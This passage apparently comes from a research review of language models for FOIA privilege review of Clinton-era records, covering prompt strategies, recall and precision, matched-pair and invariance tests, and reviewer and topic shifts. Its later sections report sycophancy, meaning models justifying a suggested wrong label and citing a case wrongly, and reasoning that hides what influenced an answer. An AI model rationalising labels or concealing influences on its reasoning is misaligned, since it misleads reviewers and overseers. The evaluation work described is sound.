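| Few-shot | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Few-shot, hard examples | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.640 |
| Chain of thought | 0.542 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.507 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Chain of thought, hard examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.731 | 0.558 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
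| Majority vote | 0.769 | 0.400 | 0.442 | 0.564 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
| Critic and judge | 0.539 | 0.477 | 0.488 | 0.540 | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| Critic and judge, hard examples | 0.561 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.553 | 0.734 | 0.689 |

Qwen did best with chain of thought and hard examples. With a recall of 0.800, it found about 1,033 of the deliberative sentences and missed about 258. With a precision of 0.542, it also wrongly flagged about 870 of the 3,211 other sentences. An analyst who read only the flagged sentences would read about 1,900, or 42% of the total, and miss one deliberative sentence in five.

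Larooij and Graus treat recall and F2 as the main measures because they consider a missed sentence worse than a false flag. But F2 is generous to a model that flags a lot. Flagging every sentence gives a precision of 1,291 / 4,502 = 0.287 and a recall of 1, so:

F2 = (5 × 0.287 × 1) / (4 × 0.287 + 1) = about 0.67

Eight of the sixteen results in the table are lower than this, including six of Qwen's eight.

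The best Qwen result also narrowly beats the 0.714 that Branting and colleagues obtained with BERT, an older language model they trained on the sentence labels. BERT's mistakes were more evenly balanced, with precision of 0.730 and recall of 0.710, and its F1 of 0.720 was higher than either newer model's best. BERT can give each sentence a score, so lowering its cutoff would probably have raised its recall. A comparison at one cutoff can't show which model would produce fewer false flags at 80% recall. BERT had the advantage of training on sentences from the same batches, sometimes from the same documents.

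The paper's recall figures for K2, the batch that was hardest for earlier classifiers, contradict each other. For chain of thought with hard examples, the paper first reports a recall of 0.754 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemini, but then attributes 0.827 to "the local model" and contrasts it with a zero-shot recall of 0.796. The second attribution is probably an error, because the paper describes this improvement over zero-shot as a reversal of the result on the full set, which is true only of Gemini, and concludes from it that bigger models can benefit from complex prompts. If 0.827 is Gemini's recall, Qwen missed about 101 of the 411 deliberative sentences in K2 and Gemini missed about 71.

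### How prompts change strictness

Much of the variation in the table reflects how readily each model flagged a sentence. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Larooij and Graus also report, helps show this. It uses all four counts of right and wrong labels, and is 1 for perfect labels and around 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. When Qwen had hard examples, adding chain of thought raised its recall from 0.615 to 0.800, but its MCC barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.484. Qwen found about 240 more deliberative sentences but also wrongly flagged about 440 more of the others. An office worried about missing deliberative sentences may accept the extra false flags, but chain of thought did not make Qwen much better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

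Examples affected the two models in opposite ways. Without them, Qwen flagged 19% of sentences and Gemini 42%. With five hard examples, both had precision of about 0.65 and recall just above 0.6. Each model's hard examples may have helped correct its bias, since Qwen's zero-shot errors were mostly misses and Gemini's were mostly false flags. But random examples also brought the two closer together. Each few-shot result depends on a small draw of sentences, so another draw could change the figures.

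*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task. Eight models graded how well web passages answered search queries, with the grading instructions fixed and the surrounding wording made ruder or more polite. The wording had little effect on most models. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed more closely with human graders when the wording was very rude or very polite, with kappa rising by about 0.05. It had been more lenient than the humans, and both kinds of wording made it stricter. Against more lenient graders, the same shift would presumably have lowered agreement.

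Some effects of wording are harder to explain. One very polite prompt lowered the kappa of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.45 to 0.27, but two equally polite versions did not. An office should try several phrasings before choosing one, and look at misses and false flags separately for each.

### Why the critic and judge lowered recall

Adding a critic and a judge to check Qwen's chain-of-thought answers cut its recall from 0.746 to 0.477 and left its precision almost unchanged.

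Larooij and Graus counted 1,538 sentences on which the critic disagreed with the first label and the judge sided with the critic:

| Change made | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative to non-deliberative | 611 | 476 | 1,087 |
| Non-deliberative to deliberative | 129 | 322 | 451 |

The critic and judge removed 476 correct flags and added only 129, a net loss of 347. That is 27 percentage points of recall on the 1,291 deliberative sentences, which matches the drop in the table. They also removed 611 false flags, but precision stayed level because they added 322 new ones and lost so many correct flags.

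The first run had flagged about 814 sentences wrongly and about 963 correctly. The critic and judge reversed three-quarters of the wrong flags, but also half of the correct ones. Of the flags they reversed, 56% were wrong, compared with 46% of all flags, so they did only slightly better than reversing flags at random.

The wording of the roles may partly explain the loss of recall. The critic had to look for flaws, and a single sentence rarely proves that a decision was still pending, so the critic could nearly always object. Gemini lost only four points of recall with the same roles, so a stronger model may be less likely to drop a flag because of a weak objection. In an office where missed passages matter most, a critic that can only add flags would be safer than one that can remove them, though reviewers would have more to read.

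### Newer models

Each of these prompts suited one model better than the other, and earlier research found the same problem. In *Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2025) had models released in 2023 and 2024 sort 214 news articles into real and fake. Of two small models, chain-of-thought prompting raised Zephyr's F1 from 77% to 85% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 89% to 78%.

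A prompt that suits one model may not suit the next version of it. Yu and colleagues kept two prompts fixed, a simpler one and one with a detailed rubric, and changed the model, comparing its answers with human grades for search results. On one test set, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% with the simpler prompt but raised it from 39% to 45% with the rubric. With the simpler prompt, Qwen3.5 9B agreed with the human graders on 36% of passages, compared with 58% for the older Qwen2.5 7B. With the rubric, the newer Qwen model did better than the older one.

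Averages also don't show how many labels change from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues report that 28% did when they switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini with the simpler prompt. They describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct answers, but agreement fell too far for that to be possible. The 28% must be a share of all answers, which would mean that the newer model was wrong on nearly half of the items the older model had got right. An office that changes models should therefore rerun its reference set and compare the two models' labels one by one.

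As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a late-2026 model on the Clinton corpus. The closest evidence comes from search tasks that do not involve legal judgement, such as those of Yu and colleagues, whose newest model was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Today's strongest models may well label the corpus better than Qwen3.5 9B or Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but how much better is unknown.

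Government use of AI is moving ahead anyway. In September, Dent (2026) warned in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that such use might lead the government to withhold even more information. At the end of November, Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* that the US health department was testing AI in its FOIA work.

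### Local and cloud models

Records awaiting review may contain legally protected information, so the choice of model also depends on where the text may be sent. Larooij and Graus write that sending uncleared documents to an outside cloud service is often legally or politically untenable, so they tested Qwen3.5 9B, which they ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. According to *OCR and redaction with Qwen 3.5*, a compressed version needs 16 to 17 GB. Compression can change a model's answers, so the compressed version needs to be tested separately.

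In this study, keeping the text in-house reduced accuracy only slightly. Gemini's best result found about 10 more deliberative sentences than Qwen's and produced about 30 fewer false flags. But Gemini's best prompt was a one-line question, while Qwen's used chain of thought and five labelled examples from similar records. An office with no labelled records could not use Qwen's best prompt, and Qwen's F2 without examples was 0.694. The researchers chose each model's best prompt using the same sentences they used to calculate the reported scores, so scores on a new collection might be somewhat lower.

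The comparison was also between a small local model and a cheap cloud one. An agency with its own servers can run much larger open-weight models, and one with an approved government cloud may be able to use a commercial model there. Before choosing a cloud service, an office needs to know whether the provider keeps the text, who can read it and whether the contract allows uncleared or privileged material. It should also ask how long the provider will keep the same model version available. With a downloaded model, the office decides when to change versions.

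A conventional classifier also runs locally and may be enough for some tasks. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test of aiR, a commercial review product based on a generative AI model they do not name, on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. The task was to judge responsiveness, which is usually easier to determine from the text than privilege. A classifier trained on 2,000 documents labelled by junior reviewers roughly matched aiR. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

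Cormack and Grossman developed the classifier's training method themselves, and the data come from a single case, so another team should repeat the comparison. They also point out that, whichever tool is more accurate, the classifier lets lawyers choose how far down the list to go, because it ranks documents and estimates its own recall at each cutoff. With aiR they found only two usable settings, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them. The yes-or-no prompts used on the Clinton corpus offer even less control, because an office that wants higher recall has to find and test a new prompt.

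## Testing whether labels follow the legal concept

An office that has chosen a prompt and a model by their scores still doesn't know why the model labels documents as it does. A model can score well by relying on surface features, which are words, names, formats or footers that often accompany a legal category but don't determine whether a document belongs to it. In a privilege review, the obvious ones are a lawyer's name and the footer "privileged and confidential". For the deliberative process privilege, they include the first person and modal verbs such as "should" and "could". A model that relies on these features will mislabel documents where they suggest the wrong legal category, but its score will hardly drop if the test set contains few such documents.

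Surface features carry information about whether a document is privileged. Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019) measured this in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, using a privilege review that predates large language models. Lawyers had marked 536,788 of 8,715,165 documents (6.2%) as privileged. Among documents with a word beginning in "privi", 37.6% were privileged, and among those with a word beginning in "counsel", 51.9% were. A model that flagged every document with a "privi" word would do far better than chance, but most of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss the 65% of privileged documents that contained no such word.

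A longer list of features solves the second problem. The lawyers in that case had drawn up more than 5,500 search terms, including law firms' names and email domains. The terms caught 94.7% of the privileged documents, with a precision of 20.4%. A model that had learned only such a list would have high recall. The reference labels can also hide the problem, because a hurried reviewer may rely on the footer too, and a model that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct.

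Names are harder to classify than footers, because privilege depends partly on who wrote to whom. A lawyer's name is legal evidence when the model takes account of the lawyer's role, but a surface feature when the name alone triggers the label. In Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a lawyer at the firm describes using Relativity's aiR for Privilege, a commercial product, in an antitrust case. An attorney first spent close to two weeks working out whether each lawyer, law firm and third party in roughly 500,000 documents was on the client's side, and the firm gave the model this information. The product then put messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice in one category, and documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer in another. The firm found that both categories needed fuller human review.

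### The words in the Clinton sentences

Larooij and Graus looked for surface features associated with the sentence labels in the Clinton corpus. They counted six kinds of word in the 268 deliberative and 1,750 non-deliberative sentences that a model had labelled correctly with all eight of their prompts.

| Share of sentences containing | Deliberative | Non-deliberative |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs (could, should) | 75.0% | 16.9% |
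| First-person words (I, our) | 84.7% | 35.2% |
| Cognitive verbs (believe, know) | 32.1% | 6.1% |
| Stative verbs (want, agree) | 82.5% | 55.4% |
| Reporting verbs (suggest, recommend) | 29.5% | 17.4% |
| Words for future time (soon, tomorrow) | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| At least two of the six kinds | 92.2% | 29.7% |
| None of them | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The differences are large, but they are correlations that would appear whether or not the model's labels followed the legal concept. People who recommend something tend to write "we should" or "I recommend", so opinion verbs are partly what "deliberative" means, and a lawyer who labelled every sentence perfectly would produce a similar table. Such correlations are especially likely with the sentence labels, because they depend only on how each sentence reads in isolation.

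The table also leaves out sentences that the model labeled incorrectly, so it covers only 21% of the deliberative sentences in the corpus and 55% of the others. If the model had been matching opinion words, its mistakes would have been recommendations without such words and factual sentences that contained them, and the table would exclude both. Counting the same words in the 1,023 deliberative sentences that the model missed with at least one prompt would be more informative.

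The model can't simply have been counting markers. About 520 of the non-deliberative sentences contained two or more kinds of marker, and the model passed every one of them with every prompt. It may have used a narrower pattern, such as a first-person word together with an opinion verb, which was the most common combination in the deliberative sentences.

Two of the example sentences are more revealing than the percentages, because the model labelled them correctly although the markers pointed the other way. One, which begins "Give all primary civil authority to HCFA", the agency that then ran Medicare, is a recommendation but contains none of the markers. Since 0.4% of 268 is one sentence, it may be the only one of its kind in the set. The other reports a California politician's remark that "we will know in the next two weeks" whether there is agreement on a bill. It contains five of the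 six kinds of marker but is non-deliberative, since it conveys only a timetable. However, the researchers picked these examples from a set that contained only correct answers, so they don't show how often the model fails on such sentences.

### Matched pairs

A better test uses matched pairs of nearly identical texts that differ in one legally decisive fact and so need different labels. Suppose an agency will decide on 10 March whether a new rule should require factories to file annual reports. On 3 March, an agency policy aide writes to the deputy director, "I think we should drop the reporting requirement." This is an internal recommendation made before the decision, so the deliberative process privilege covers it.

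On the same day, a lobbyist for the manufacturers sends the deputy director the same sentence. The lobbyist is an outsider pressing a client's interest, so this message is neither internal nor exempt.

Both messages can also be written without an opinion verb or the first person, which gives a second pair. The last column shows the labels from a model that relies only on opinion words.

| Sender | Text | Correct label | Label from wording alone |
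|---|---|---|---|
| Aide | "I think we should drop the reporting requirement." | Exempt | Exempt (right) |
| Lobbyist | "I think we should drop the reporting requirement." | Not exempt | Exempt (wrong) |
| Aide | "Best option: drop the reporting requirement." | Exempt | Not exempt (wrong) |
| Lobbyist | "Best option: drop the reporting requirement." | Not exempt | Not exempt (right) |

The model labels two of the four items correctly but gets neither pair fully right. The texts within a pair are identical, so a model that relies only on the wording gives both the same label, and exactly one is correct. This holds for any number of pairs and for any model that ignores the deciding fact, including one that flags everything. Random guessing would also get about half the items right, but it would get both items right in about a quarter of the pairs. A score near zero on complete pairs is therefore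 a clear sign that the model is ignoring the sender.

Accuracy on single items can hide this failure. If a model labels a share *a* of the items correctly, where *a* is at least one half, its share of pairs with both items correct can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 to *a*. A model that labels 85% of items correctly may therefore get both items right in anywhere from 70% to 85% of pairs.

An office could build such a test as follows.

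1. Choose one deciding fact, such as the sender's employer, the date of the decision or whether a lawyer was giving legal or business advice. Start from real records on whose labels the expert reviewers agreed.

2. Change that fact everywhere it appears, including the signature and any quoted emails, and leave everything else alone. Then have a lawyer label the new version without seeing the old label, because some edits don't have the legal effect their writer intended. If the aide's email is redated to 12 March, for example, it may be a recommendation to reopen the decision, which would be predecisional again.

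3. Add versions that mention the fact only to deny it, and versions that merely imply it. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that judge emotional-support conversations in Korean, used this design. Its short dialogues differ in one sentence by the client, which leaves out an exception to the rule, denies it, states it or hints at it. A privilege test could include "I'm not writing as your lawyer here", which contains the expected word and points the other way.

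4. Submit each version separately, so that the model can't compare them, and count complete pairs. Also count how often the model gave both versions the same label and how often it reversed the two, since only the first of these errors suggests that it ignored the fact.

5. Report how many independent records the pairs came from. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models catch an answer that relies on a legal clause after another has replaced it. Its sealed test set has 42 cases, but they rest on 14 clauses, which came from only eight amending laws or similar instruments. In the same way, twenty rewrites of one email are much weaker evidence than pairs made from twenty emails.

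Invented pairs can feel artificial, so real records whose wording suggests the wrong legal label are also worth adding. The Clinton corpus contains some, such as the exempt paragraph about the maths and science quiz and the non-exempt letter from NOW Legal Defense. A researcher could collect every exempt paragraph in which Branting and colleagues found no deliberative sentence, and every non-exempt paragraph in which an outsider gives an opinion. The prompt would have to include the header and the surrounding text.

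Neither Baron and colleagues nor Larooij and Graus report a separate score for such cases. ChatGPT-3.5 would probably have done badly on them, because Baron and colleagues mention "a fair number of inaccurate choices" about whether a document was internal at all. Larooij and Graus's test could not have revealed this kind of error, since its sentence labels don't depend on who wrote the sentence.

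### Edits that should not change the label

The two messages from the aide make a different kind of test, which researchers call an invariance test. The label should stay the same when the wording changes. This kind of test works well for email footers. An office can delete "privileged and confidential" from emails that contain legal advice, add it to lunch invitations, and count how many labels change.

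Deleting a lawyer's name may remove the only evidence that a lawyer took part, in which case the label perhaps ought to change. It is safer to replace the name with "Attorney 1", which keeps the role, and then to run a second version with "Employee 1", which removes it. The label should stay the same in the first version. A lawyer has to decide before the test whether it should also stay the same in the second, because that depends on the document.

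The test should also include scanning errors, typing errors and paraphrases. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a suitable design, which keeps the legal prompts fixed and adds noise only to the text under analysis. This resembles document review, where the office controls the prompt but has to accept documents as they come. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for making very small edits to text, lists twelve cases in which a harmless-looking change, sometimes just a doubled space, turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. All twelve were chosen because they were failures, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

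Some labels change between runs on identical text, so the office should run the unedited documents twice and compare the labels. If 2% of labels change between identical runs and 9% change after the footer is removed, the removal probably accounts for about seven percentage points.

Passing an invariance test is weak evidence by itself, because a model that flags nothing never changes a label and so always passes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, asked models to name the statutes that applied to Chinese criminal cases, and edited the cases in two ways. Some edits changed a material fact, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally, and so should have changed the answer, while others added misleading material that should have made no difference, such as a reference to an inapplicable statute. They compared GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, their system in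 which GPT-5.2 extracts the facts and a logic program checks them against formal versions of the statutes.

| | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Material edits: answer changed | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Material edits: correctness of statutes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Misleading edits: answer stayed the same | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Under the paper's formula, the first row counts any change of answer as a success, even a change to another wrong statute, so an erratic model scores well on it. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in about 94% of the cases with misleading material, so its 0.74 on the material edits is weak evidence that it was responding to the law. The second row is more useful because it depends on choosing the right statutes. The third row probably overstates the problem for an ordinary review. Many of the misleading edits were deliberate attacks, including instructions to reach a particular verdict,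 and adding one statute to a correct list would count as a change. A yes-or-no label on an ordinary email should change less often.

Another test removes the deciding content. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) deleted the question from multiple-choice items about law, leaving only the four possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still picked the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 87% when it saw the question. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 60% instead of 78%. Guessing would give 25%. Both models may have remembered some of the questions, which come from an old public test, but either way their normal scores overstate how well they reason about the law. The equivalent test in document review is to delete the body of each email and submit only the header and footer. Some of the score should remain, since senders and recipients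 are legitimate evidence, but if it barely drops, the model was making little use of what the emails said.

### Whether the model follows the definition in the prompt

Carefully defining "deliberative" in a prompt helps only if the model applies the definition. The model may instead use the word's ordinary meaning, and for most documents both meanings lead to the same label.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated the effect of label names from that of definitions by shuffling the definitions in a set of coding instructions, so that the definition of one category appeared under the name of another. A model that followed the instructions would apply each name according to its new definition. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, on three collections of political texts, using 1,000 documents from each and ten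 different shuffles.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos (49 categories) | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Mistral-7B rarely followed the new definitions. In two collections, it mostly gave labels that fit neither the original definitions nor the new ones, so shuffling the definitions may have disrupted its labeling more than it revealed a reliance on the familiar names. A person who found "march" defined as something else might also disregard the definition as a misprint. These results come from a weak model given strange instructions, and today's best models may do much better.

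Two further results from Mishra and colleagues matter more for an office with a store of old decisions. Training Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on labelled examples raised their scores on the normal task but also increased their adherence to the original labels in every comparison, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their use of the new definitions clearly improved in only one of six cases, by two points. The second result concerns putting the most similar past examples into the prompt. On the two tasks where this helped Mistral-7B a lot, copying the most common label among those examples gave 74% to 93% of the same gain. If an agency adopts a new reading of the law, a model trained on its old labels, or shown them in the prompt, might therefore keep applying the old one.

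Better instructions can raise a model's score without making it follow them reliably. He and Brandt (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, gave four open-source models fuller definitions for coding political events, and average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.63. But when they reversed only the order of the definitions, 21% of the labels on a set of 312 examples changed. An office that lists several exemptions in one prompt can run the same check in an afternoon. Neither this check nor many of the seven tests of model behaviour proposed in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) require reference labels, so an office can run them before paying lawyers to label anything.

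The two 2018 rulings on Exemption 5 disagree about talking points, which allows a more natural test than shuffled definitions. An office could run the same documents twice, with a different ruling written into the prompt each time. Only the labels on talking points should change. If they don't, the model is not following the instruction, and if many other labels change as well, it is responding to something besides the rule.

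### Wrong answers and irrelevant content in the prompt

A model may also take its label from an earlier reviewer's decision in the prompt, or from a line in the document where the author claims that it is privileged. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to agree with a claim because someone made it.

Baron and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023. One example was a memo about compensation for uranium miners with lung cancer. Option A would have paid partial compensation to miners whose cancer probably didn't come from radiation in the mines. Option B would have paid only miners whose cancer probably came from that radiation. Both options were exempt because they were proposals in a memo asking for a decision.

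When the researchers supplied no answer, ChatGPT labelled Option B a recommendation and Option A "a final decision", and marked only B as exempt. When they stated that both were deliberative, it produced an argument that both were exempt. When they stated that both were factual, it produced an argument that neither was. In support, it cited a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, as a ruling on Exemption 5, but that case was about Exemption 2, which covers agencies' personnel rules.

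ChatGPT generated a justification for the wrong label in most of the researchers' trials, though in at least one it rejected a false statement that a passage was deliberative. The researchers don't report how many wrong labels they tried, so there is no error rate to compare with those of later models.

The researchers also tested the effect of an irrelevant request. They gave ChatGPT a passage describing how opponents of a plan to cut off Social Security payments to suspected Nazis would protest, and asked it to "cite any Ulysses S. Grant" in support of its answer. ChatGPT still labelled the passage likely exempt, but its reasons now included a quotation from Grant's first inaugural address, which it connected to open government. In a repeat run, ChatGPT had also cited the law-enforcement exemption for this passage. The researchers suspect that the word "prosecution" prompted it to do so.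 If so, a surface feature of the text clearly influenced the answer.

Nobody appears to have repeated the wrong-label test on Exemption 5 with a newer model. The closest legal evidence comes from Molfetta and colleagues, who wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another. Models answered from memory, then with the real legal texts, then with texts the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer, for instance by changing a date or the area where a law applied. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading.

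| | From memory | With real texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The two stronger models scored below chance on the altered texts, so they were clearly following those texts. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. A simpler explanation is that the stronger models read more accurately, and the same accuracy that helps them with genuine texts misleads them when a text has been altered. An office partly wants this behaviour, because a model reviewing documents should rely on the record it is given. The danger comes from the legal material that the office adds itself. If the prompt contains an outdated summary of the law, a strong model will probably apply it to every document.

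Evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from other fields. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) covers engineering problems about the forces in trusses. Each model received a student's correct solution and a question in which the student insisted the solution was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the right verdict 56.5% of the time and MiniMax-M3 73.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and another open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored below every proprietary model tested. Some failures occurred on problems the model could not solve anyway, so the raw figures overstate sycophancy in the weaker models.

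An office can avoid that confusion by having the model label each passage three times, once with no suggestion, once with the correct label suggested and once with a wrong label suggested. It should also let the model answer "uncertain". *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses that option to distinguish models that switch from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one from models that only lose confidence. In a review, an "uncertain" answer sends the passage to a person, while a wrong label may cause it to be wrongly released or withheld.

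### What a model's reasons show about its label

Many review tools print a short explanation beside each label, and a reviewer may take it as an account of how the model decided. The uranium memo gives reason to doubt this, because ChatGPT-3.5 wrote equally fluent explanations for opposite labels on the same text when the answer in the prompt changed.

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always mention what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions about general and scientific subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with different hints, such as a claim that the user favoured a certain answer. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29% of those that contained one. In these runs, the share in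 which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints about the user's opinion, the average was 54%.

These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same runs gave overall rates up to 13 points apart, and that on hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Still, even the best model in the test failed to acknowledge the hint about one time in ten.

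A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. Final answers may also lack acknowledgements because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an office that keeps only the final answer loses most of the signs that something improper affected the label.

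When a model gives in to a wrong suggestion, its reasoning may look like ordinary argument. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 101 answers in which a small reasoning model had wrongly agreed with a user, and identified the sentences that pushed it most towards the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 41% of these sentences as plausible but false reasoning and 22% as open deference to the user. A reviewer looking for signs of deference would have missed many of these sentences.

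The prompt can also require reasons that the model has no basis for giving. Larooij and Graus used a chain-of-thought prompt that required the model to state whether a decision was still pending, although it saw only one sentence. The model could only infer this from the subject and the wording, such as "would" or "could", so a step meant to make it apply the legal test may have made it rely more on surface features.

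An office can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the model labels the aide's email exempt "because it is an internal recommendation", the same email from the lobbyist should get a different label. If the model labels both exempt, the sender did not determine the first label, and the explanation was false. This test works best for facts the privilege requires. If a document qualifies on two separate grounds, such as legal advice and work product, it should stay protected when one is removed, so an unchanged label would not show that the explanation was false.

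An explanation can help a reviewer even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced the label, because it often contains claims the reviewer can check. For example, if the explanation describes the sender as a White House aide, the reviewer can verify that against a staff list.

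## Testing on different reviewers, custodians and topics

A model that labels one official's files well may do worse on another's. The new files cover other subjects, their author may phrase recommendations differently, and the lawyer who writes the reference labels may read the privilege more broadly. Most of the evidence on how much this matters for the deliberative process privilege comes from older software. Researchers trained it on labelled examples from the Clinton corpus and described it in papers from 2021 and 2023.

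### Four combinations of reviewer and custodian

In a 2021 paper, Baron and colleagues trained three classifiers. Two of them, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), use word counts from each paragraph. The third, a sequence tagger, labels each word using the neighbouring words as context, and flags a paragraph if enough of its words are tagged. The researchers varied whether the training and test records came from the same custodian and whether the same lawyer had labelled both, which gives four combinations.

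When both were the same, they used cross-validation. They divided the paragraphs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Otherwise they trained on some batches and tested on others. The table gives the best F1 of the three classifiers in each test and, in brackets, the reviewer whose labels they used.

| Test records | Training records | Training paragraphs | Best F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
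|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan (A) | Same files (A) | about 1,820 | 0.703 | 0.493 |
| Kagan (A) | Rice (A) | 466 | 0.538 | 0.493 |
| Kagan without K2 (A) | K2 (B) | 447 | 0.526 | 0.481 |
| Rice (A) | Same files (A) | about 370 | 0.707 | 0.387 |
| Rice (A) | Kagan (A) | 2,271 | 0.573 | 0.390 |
| Rice (A) | K2 (B) | 447 | 0.578 | 0.390 |
| K2 (B) | Same files (B) | about 360 | 0.821 | 0.677 |
| K2 (B) | Kagan without K2 (A) | 1,824 | 0.780 | 0.678 |
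| K2 (B) | Rice (A) | 466 | 0.735 | 0.678 |

Across the four combinations, the highest score was 0.835, from cross-validation on K2 with the labels the two lawyers had agreed on. A rule that passed K2's headers and signature blocks, about 100 in all, and flagged everything else would have scored nearly as high, at 0.793. When the researchers trained on other files and tested on the same consensus labels, the best scores were 0.780 and 0.738, both below the rule's score.

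Picking the best of three classifiers after testing also overstates performance, because an office could not have known in advance which one to use. When trained on Reviewer A's labels and tested on Reviewer B's, the SVM found 94% of the exempt paragraphs in K2, while logistic regression, trained on the same paragraphs, found 31%.

### Separating the causes

The best F1 on Rice's files fell from 0.707 in cross-validation to 0.573 when the classifiers were trained on Kagan's files instead. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop, because Kagan's files provided about six times as many paragraphs. Training on K2 alone, with a different lawyer's labels and a fifth as many paragraphs, gave 0.578. So neither the reviewer nor the amount of training data seems to have made much difference in this test on new files.

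The effect of the reviewer is harder to isolate on K2. The best F1 fell from 0.821 to 0.780 when the training labels came from Reviewer A, but the training files also changed. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same classifier against A's original labels for K2, and the researchers report no such test.

Differences in topic may account for much of the apparent custodian effect. Baron and colleagues also held out one topic at a time and trained on every paragraph on the other topics. Rice's files cover four topics, so the training data for each test included Rice's files on the other three. Logistic regression scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on three of the topics and 0.39 on the fourth, which had only 45 paragraphs. It had scored 0.68 in cross-validation and 0.53 on Rice's files after training only on Kagan's. Adding Rice's files on other topics therefore seems to have recovered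 only part of that loss.

The same pattern holds for the corpus as a whole. On each of the nine largest topics, which make up 84% of the paragraphs, the best F1 was between 0.51 and 0.63, even though at least 2,000 paragraphs remained for training. On drug policy, the largest topic, two of the three classifiers did worse than flagging every paragraph.

The words that logistic regression weighted most heavily help explain why. In one run, the strongest indicators of "exempt" included "option" and "idea", which would be useful in almost any policy file, but also "vouchers" and "accreditation". The strongest indicators against it included "radiation", "experiments" and "prisoner". The classifier had partly learned which of Kagan's subjects came with factual paperwork, and those associations are useless or misleading in a file about child support.

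The lowest score that Baron and colleagues later singled out, in 2023, was an F1 of 0.525 (precision 0.410, recall 0.730). It came from training on Rice's files and testing on Kagan's, with headers and signatures removed from both. Cross-validation on Kagan's files with the same text removed gave 0.704, and flagging every document gave 0.549. Baron and colleagues attribute the drop to the different kind of records and note that there was also less training data. This test can't separate the two causes, because Rice's batch is only about a quarter the size of the training sets used in cross-validation.

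Baron and colleagues also tested the effect of adding batch E5, which holds easy documents such as newspaper articles. They trained classifiers on K2 and tested them on Kagan's other batches, with and without E5's 286 paragraphs. F1 ignores non-exempt paragraphs that a classifier correctly passes, so the score would have stayed the same if a classifier had passed all 286. Logistic regression's F1 fell from 0.526 to 0.492. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 35% of the easy paragraphs as exempt, almost the same share as for the other non-exempt paragraphs. They also imply that the SVM flagged about three-quarters of both groups. The classifiers processed each paragraph in isolation, with no indication that it came from a newspaper. Adding easy documents to the training data hardly changed the results on Rice's files.

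### Leakage between training and test data

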